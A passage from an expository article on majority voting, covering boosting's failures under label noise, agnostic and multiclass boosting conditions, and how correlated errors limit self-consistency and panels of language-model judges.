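| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Puller | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The voter h₁ alone is right on all four examples. If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, an example with vote total s has an average AdaBoost loss of 0.9·exp(−s) + 0.1·exp(s), which is lowest at s ≈ 1.1. For the large-margin example, s is the weight of h₁, so that weight has to stay near 1.1. Raising it to 110 would bring the vote totals of the other three examples to 1.1 too, but the flipped copies of the large-margin example would then add 0.1·exp(110) to its average loss.

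An efficient way to reduce the loss on the small-margin examples is to give weight to h₂, which raises the puller's total five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's. The loss is lowest when h₁ has a weight of about 1.13 and h₂ about 10.4. The totals are then 1.13 on the large-margin example, 0.53 on the puller and −0.09 on each penalizer, so the vote is wrong on both penalizers, which are two of the four examples. With clean labels, the weight of h₁ could grow without limit and the vote would be right on all four.

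More data does not help, because the failure is already present in the average loss. Long and Servedio also proved that stopping early or limiting the total weight in advance does not restore noise tolerance.

The theorem uses voters with graded answers, so the experiments also included ordinary yes-or-no voters. Each dataset had 4,000 examples on which a plain majority of 21 voters was always right before 10% of the labels were flipped. The plain majority would therefore have a training error of 10%. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had an average training error of 33%, LogitBoost 30%, and MadaBoost, a variant that limits the weights of misclassified examples, 27%.

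### The loss or the model

One response was to use a non-convex loss. Freund's BrownBoost stops fitting examples that the voters keep getting wrong, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in its favour. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) tests a version of AdaBoost with an adjustable loss on a breast-cancer dataset. At every noise level above zero, it was more accurate on clean test data with a non-convex loss than with a convex one.

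Another response is to use a convex loss that can fall below zero. The simplest such loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − y·F(x). Random label flips at rate η multiply every voter's edge by 1 − 2η, so the voters keep the same order, and the same vote minimises this loss on a large sample. However, if the total weight is limited, that vote puts all of it on the voter with the largest edge, which removes the benefit of voting. Mazuelas and Álvarez note that such losses can give poor accuracy even on clean labels.

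In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) attribute the failure to the restriction to weighted votes over fixed voters, not to the loss or to boosting. In the example above, 90% of the copies of every point carry the label +1, so the best prediction is +1 everywhere. A weighted vote over h₁ and h₂ cannot give the same positive total on all four examples, but a decision tree can, even before its first split. Their boosting algorithm builds trees, nearest-neighbour rules or weighted votes with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, the trees and nearest-neighbour rules always reached the best prediction, while the weighted votes fell to coin-toss accuracy once the small numbers in the table were small enough.

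A third voter that always answers +1 would also make the vote succeed here, but only because all the examples are positive. If we add the mirror image of each example, with the signs of all the numbers and the label flipped, the best weight for the constant voter is zero by symmetry, and the vote fails again. A tree that splits on the sign of h₁ still succeeds.

Long and Servedio had anticipated part of this reply. They pointed out that known proofs of boosting's convergence to the best possible error assume a class rich enough that all errors carry an equally small penalty. Their class of two voters is not that rich. However, richer models need more rounds in the guarantees of Mansour and colleagues, where the number grows like 1/γ² for weighted votes but exponentially in 1/γ² for trees. These guarantees also cover only the training data.

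### When no classifier is perfect

Agnostic boosting drops the assumption that some rule labels every point correctly. The goal is an error of at most L* + ε, where L* is the error of the best rule in a reference class F.

The definition of a weak learner changes to match. Let the correlation of a classifier be its accuracy minus its error, which is twice its edge. Under every distribution of labeled points, an agnostic weak learner must return a classifier with correlation at least

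γ₀ × (best correlation in F) − ε₀.

With γ₀ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.02, if the best rule in F is 90% accurate, its correlation is 0.8, so the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.06, or 53% accuracy. If the best rule is 60% accurate, the weak learner need not beat chance. On the point that occurs twice with opposite labels, every rule has correlation zero, so any rule meets the condition, and wrong labels no longer make it impossible to meet.

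da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, proved that it is enough to have γ₀ > ε₀ and, up to logarithmic factors,

d/(γ₀ − ε₀)² × (L*/ε² + 1/ε)

examples, where d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. With d = 10, γ₀ − ε₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and all constants set to 1, this is 100,000 examples if L* is zero and 1.1 million if L* is 10%. Earlier efficient methods need more. Ignoring d, the requirement is of order 1/(γ₀ε)⁴ for the method of Kalai and Kanade (2009) and 1/(γ₀ε)³ for that of Ghai and Singh (2024). A later method by Ghai and Singh needs only order 1/(γ₀ε)² labeled examples, but also order 1/(γ₀ε)³ unlabeled ones.

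The 2025 algorithm boosts on every possible relabeling of the training set, so its running time is exponential in the sample size. In *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) reach nearly the same guarantee in time polynomial in the sample size when the other quantities are fixed. They also report a lower bound showing that, in general, no method can use substantially fewer labeled examples.

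The algorithm splits the data in half. It runs the weak learner on every selection of m₀ examples from the first half, where m₀ is the number the weak learner needs. Then it forms every plain vote over a fixed number of the resulting classifiers and returns the one with the fewest mistakes on the second half. At least one of these votes is very probably good. The best rule in F makes no mistakes on the examples it labels correctly, so the weak learner has an ordinary edge of (γ₀ − ε₀)/2 on those examples, and AdaBoost would fit them all. We don't know which examples these are, but the votes very probably include the one AdaBoost would have built from them. The method is impractical because, with m₀ = 100, the bound on the number of calls to the weak learner is of order n¹⁰³.

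The vote's error therefore approaches L*, the error of the best rule in F, rather than zero. This is still a strong guarantee when the label noise is random. If the true rule is in F and 10% of the labels are flipped, L* is 0.1 on the noisy data. A classifier with error e on the true labels has error 0.1 + 0.8e on the noisy ones, so a classifier within 0.01 of L* has an error of at most 1.25% on the true labels. The theorem assumes an agnostic weak learner, which is a stronger assumption than a learner that beats chance on clean labels.

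### Why beating 1/k is not enough

With k classes, random guessing is right 1/k of the time. A plurality vote predicts the label with the most weight. The table shows two voters' predictions for three points from three classes.

| Voter | x₁ (class A) | x₂ (class B) | x₃ (class C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | A | A | C |
| W | B | B | C |

Under any weighting of the points, the better of the two voters is right on x₃ and on at least half of the remaining weight, so its accuracy is at least ½, well above ⅓. But each voter gives x₁ and x₂ the same answer, so every weighted vote does too and is wrong on at least one of them.

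Freund and Schapire's simplest multiclass extension, AdaBoost.M1, requires accuracy above ½ under every weighting of the examples. By the minimax theorem, some weighted vote then gives the correct label more than half of the total vote on every example. But this requirement is too strong for simple classifiers. In letter recognition, a decision stump can predict only two of the 26 letters, so its accuracy is at most 7.7% when all letters are equally common.

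### Conditions that do suffice

Their other extension, AdaBoost.M2, replaces the error with the pseudoloss. The booster puts weights on pairs of an example and one of its wrong labels. For each pair, a classifier's loss is 0 if it names the correct label, 1 if it names the wrong label in the pair, and ½ if it names any other label. The full definition also allows graded answers. The pseudoloss is the weighted average of these losses, and it must be at most ½ − γ under every weighting of the pairs.

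V and W fail this condition. With half of the weight on the pair (x₁, B) and half on (x₂, A), each voter loses 0 on one pair and 1 on the other, so its pseudoloss is ½. The condition is mild for letters, since an accuracy of 2/26 already gives an edge of 0.02 when all pairs have equal weight. By the minimax theorem, the condition holds exactly when some vote gives the correct label at least 2γ more weight than any wrong label on every example. However, the weak learner has to handle k − 1 weights for every example and minimise the pseudoloss instead of its error rate.

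*A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2013) puts such conditions into one framework. In each round, the booster sets a penalty for predicting each label on each example, and the weak classifier's total penalty must be no higher than that of a random guess slightly biased towards the correct labels. The paper shows that AdaBoost.M1 requires more of its weak classifiers than boosting needs and that merely beating 1/k accuracy is not enough. It also identifies the weakest conditions that suffice.

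*Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely, Mansour and Moran, 2023) returns to plain accuracy by giving each example a list of j labels that includes the correct one. The learner must be right with probability at least 1/j + γ, for every j from 2 upwards. By the minimax theorem, some weighted vote then gives the correct label more than 1/j of the weight on every training example. At most j − 1 labels can have that much weight, so keeping only those labels shortens the list. Repeating this leaves only the correct label. V and W are enough to shorten the lists from three labels to two, but they cannot beat ½ on x₁ and x₂ with the list {A, B}.

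### Guarantees about kinds of mistakes

Even with two classes, a weak learner's guarantee can take forms other than a limit on its total error. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes*, consider separate limits: z₁ on the probability of a false positive and z₂ on that of a false negative. In 2025 they had shown that boosting can turn such a guarantee into any desired accuracy exactly when

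√z₁ + √z₂ < 1.

The square roots come from comparing the learner with a biased coin. Suppose a share p of the points is positive and the coin labels each point positive with probability q. It produces false positives with probability (1 − p)q and false negatives with probability p(1 − q). Some q keeps these within their limits, z₁ and z₂, if z₁/(1 − p) + z₂/p is at least 1. The smallest value of this sum over all p is (√z₁ + √z₂)², so if √z₁ + √z₂ is at least 1, a coin can meet the limits for every p. Limits of 0.01 and 0.7 are boostable, although the total error may be as high as 71%, while limits of 0.25 and 0.25 are not.

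The 2026 paper covers learners that may meet a different pair of limits on each distribution. A learner that always meets (0, ½) can be boosted, and so can one that always meets (½, 0). A learner that only has to meet one or the other on each distribution is useless, because always predicting the more common class meets this requirement. In general, boosting works exactly when no weighted average (z₁, z₂) of the allowed pairs satisfies √z₁ + √z₂ ≥ 1. The paper's algorithm does not need to know the allowed pairs in advance.

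With two classes, every guarantee of this kind thus either can be boosted to any accuracy or is no better than a coin flip. Bressan and colleagues showed in *Of Dice and Games* (2025) that with more classes, some guarantees fall in between. Accuracy above ⅓ on three classes is one example. It is enough to rule out one wrong label for every training example, but may not be enough to choose between the other two.

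## Majority votes among language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. One model can therefore give different answers to the same question and supply any number of votes. The votes can also come from several different models. In both cases the most common answer wins, but the votes depend on one another in different ways.

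### One model, many answers

If the model and the prompt stay fixed, repeated answers to one question are independent draws from the same distribution. As draws are added, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The accuracy of a vote over classifiers from repeated training runs also approaches a limit.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 70% of the questions the model is right with probability 0.6, and on the other 30% with probability 0.3. A single answer is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51% of the time. The last column shows the accuracy Condorcet's theorem would give for a majority vote if the probability were 0.51 on every question.

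| Answers sampled | Accuracy on the 70% | Accuracy on the 30% | Accuracy on all questions | If 0.51 on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.078 | 0.551 | 0.527 |
| 101 | 0.979 | below 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.580 |
| 10,001 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.977 |

At first, the vote does better than the theorem predicts from the average, because it improves quickly on the larger group. It then stops improving at 70%.

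With more than two possible answers, the limit depends on how the model's errors are spread among the wrong answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each wrong answer less often, the right answer eventually wins, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. In the example, the limit would then be 100%. But with four options and the wrong answers at 0.233 each, the right one is likely to lead only after several hundred samples. If one wrong answer instead has probability 0.4, the limit is 70% again.

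Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning many times, and the vote counts only the final answers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

Results are less favourable on harder questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions, using two small models.

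| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The average rose even though scores on most questions fell, because scores on a few questions rose a lot, by up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Choosing the best number of samples for each question using the correct answers would have given 48.6% and 44.0%, though these figures are a few points too high because the same samples were used for choosing and scoring. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight samples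 if at least six agreed, and otherwise drawing all 64. This gave almost the same accuracy as always drawing 64, with about two thirds of the samples.

The model's confidence in its own answer did not help either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, it still typically gave its own letter over 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the final letter is practically fixed, whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

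### How reasoning changes the wrong answers

Newer models often produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of this reasoning by running Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. The comparison covered two model sizes and five benchmarks, with eight answers per question.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On 500 competition-maths problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote, so voting should help less when reasoning is on.

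Going from one sample to eight on the maths problems added 1.1 points for the reasoning models in the study and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, and both groups closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy. Reasoning also makes errors rarer. In the Qwen3 comparisons, fewer than half of the samples were right on 13.6% of the questions with reasoning and on 36.9% without. The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

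### A million steps without a mistake

Voting has worked strikingly well on long tasks made of easy steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils the solution.

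Separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Calls for a given move continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

To see why a lead of k votes is so effective, let each call be right with probability p, and suppose that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. This holds for every such sequence, so

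P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The probability of getting all s steps right is the probability of getting one step right, raised to the power s. With p = 0.999 and no voting, a perfect run of a million steps is practically impossible. Voting on each step until one answer leads by two votes raises the probability of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

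The table gives the lead required for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and the average number of votes this takes.

| Accuracy of one call | Lead required | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |

Meyerson and colleagues estimated that ordinary calls had an error rate of about one in 1,000, or 99.9% accuracy per step. They calculated that a lead of three votes was the smallest that would give a 95% chance of an error-free run, and the same lead is the smallest for any accuracy between 99.64% and 99.98%. The full run had no errors. In principle, calls that are right 51% of the time could reach the same 95% chance, but this would take about 22 billion calls, and the 51% accuracy would have to hold on every step.

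That last condition matters more than the average accuracy, because the run succeeds only if the model's most common answer is right at each of the million steps. A few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. At step 10,241, some calls misread which disk lay on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move, and choosing a move took 18 votes. Across the whole run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from confused reasoning.

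The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the prompt contained the complete strategy, the steps were nearly uniform, and two answers could be compared exactly. The result applies only to carrying out a known plan, and the harder problem of finding the plan is left to other methods.

### Nine judges

Developers often use language models to judge text, for instance to decide which of two answers is better, and they combine several judges in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main task, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common label counted as correct.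 Individual judges were 64% to 72% accurate.

Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and computed the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The correlations averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the earlier formula for the effective number of voters, nine judges with this average correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6.

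To see how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label, given the true label, and then simulated panels whose members vote independently at these rates. Kohli used three other datasets as checks: a second one of the same kind, one about choosing the more likely explanation of events, and RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

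| Data | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench (better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so not everyone can get the results in the third column. Still, the panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of the four datasets.

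Some items are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. To measure this effect, Kohli estimated the judges' error rates separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. The judges therefore share errors that human disagreement does not predict. Some items may still be hard for language models in particular, but that is another way of describing shared errors.

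Disputed labels also account for some of the judges' shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would predict less than one, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's wrong answer on those items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers are on each side in 61% of cases. Frequent unanimity among moderately accurate models is therefore a warning sign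 that they may not be independent, unless the questions are easy.

Zhang (2026) reports an extreme case in *Unanimously Bullish*, a record of daily buy or sell calls on 24 large US stocks by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a call on a stock, all three calls were to buy more than 95% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with Zhang's estimate of 64.9% for independent voters. This is one person's trading record over less than a year, and the models' errors may be less correlated on other tasks.

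### Where to set the threshold

Many votes decide whether to accept or reject something, and wrongly accepting is seldom as harmful as wrongly rejecting. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four such tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked maths solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions.

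Unlike Kohli, they measured the correlation between voters' hidden scores. In their model, each voter has a hidden score for every item and approves the item if the score is on the right side of a cutoff. For pairs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from different families, this correlation was about 0.6, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between their errors, close to Kohli's figure. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and voting over three of them barely reduced the loss.

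In this model, the error of a very large majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this error is 13.9%, so even an unlimited number of voters would remove less than a third of a single voter's 20% error. In the measured votes, going from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss on three tasks and raised it slightly on the maths task.

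Li and Hai define the loss as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items accepted. The factor κ combines how common bad items are with how much worse it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. For example, suppose κ is 4 and seven independent voters each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones. Requiring four approvals rejects 3.3% of the good items and accepts 7.1% of the bad ones, for a loss of 0.316. Requiring five approvals rejects 14.8% and accepts 1.3%, which lowers the loss to 0.200. With a small κ, the best threshold can be below a majority.

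To test this on real votes, they estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half, averaged over values of κ from ¼ to 4. Losses are multiplied by 100.

| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the 15.7% reduction comes just from taking costs into account. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but contributed much less to the reduction. If models err together more on bad items than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine can be weaker evidence of quality than eight, because full agreement may come from a shared mistake.

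### What has been tried against shared errors

Using different models helps compared with sampling one model repeatedly, but the choice of developer seems to matter little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs within a family and pairs across families after accounting for the models' ability.

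Weighting the judges changed little. Kohli compared the plain vote with three alternatives. The first weights judges by their accuracy on labelled examples. The second, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The third uses measured correlations to give less weight to judges that repeat each other's mistakes.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
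|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The correlation-based weights gave both the largest gain and the largest loss. For repeated samples, Althoubi tried weighting each answer by signs of the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was reliably better than the plain vote. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

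In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Li and Hai found that, among eleven open-weight models, the estimated correlation on bad items fell with step-by-step reasoning on all four tasks, though the change on the maths task was within the margin of error. They found no clear change for the strongest models.

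Larger gains have come from examining the reasoning behind the votes. Yang and colleagues arrange the agents' written solutions in a tree, so that solutions share a branch for as long as their steps agree. Where solutions diverge, another model compares the next few steps on each side and picks the side whose reasoning is better supported. The team trained this model on examples in which the number of agents on a branch did not indicate whether it was right. Across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks, the method beat the majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points on average, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems. Asking a model to judge the complete solutions did about as well as the majority vote overall.

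Recovery rates like these leave out the cases in which a check replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts both corrected and spoiled answers for three open reasoning models on competition maths. It compares three kinds of check, which are further reasoning by the same model, running a program, and consulting a second model. When the check was a program, override rules that gained about the same accuracy differed in how many right answers they spoiled. A second model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the experiments did not show that this beats using the more accurate model alone.
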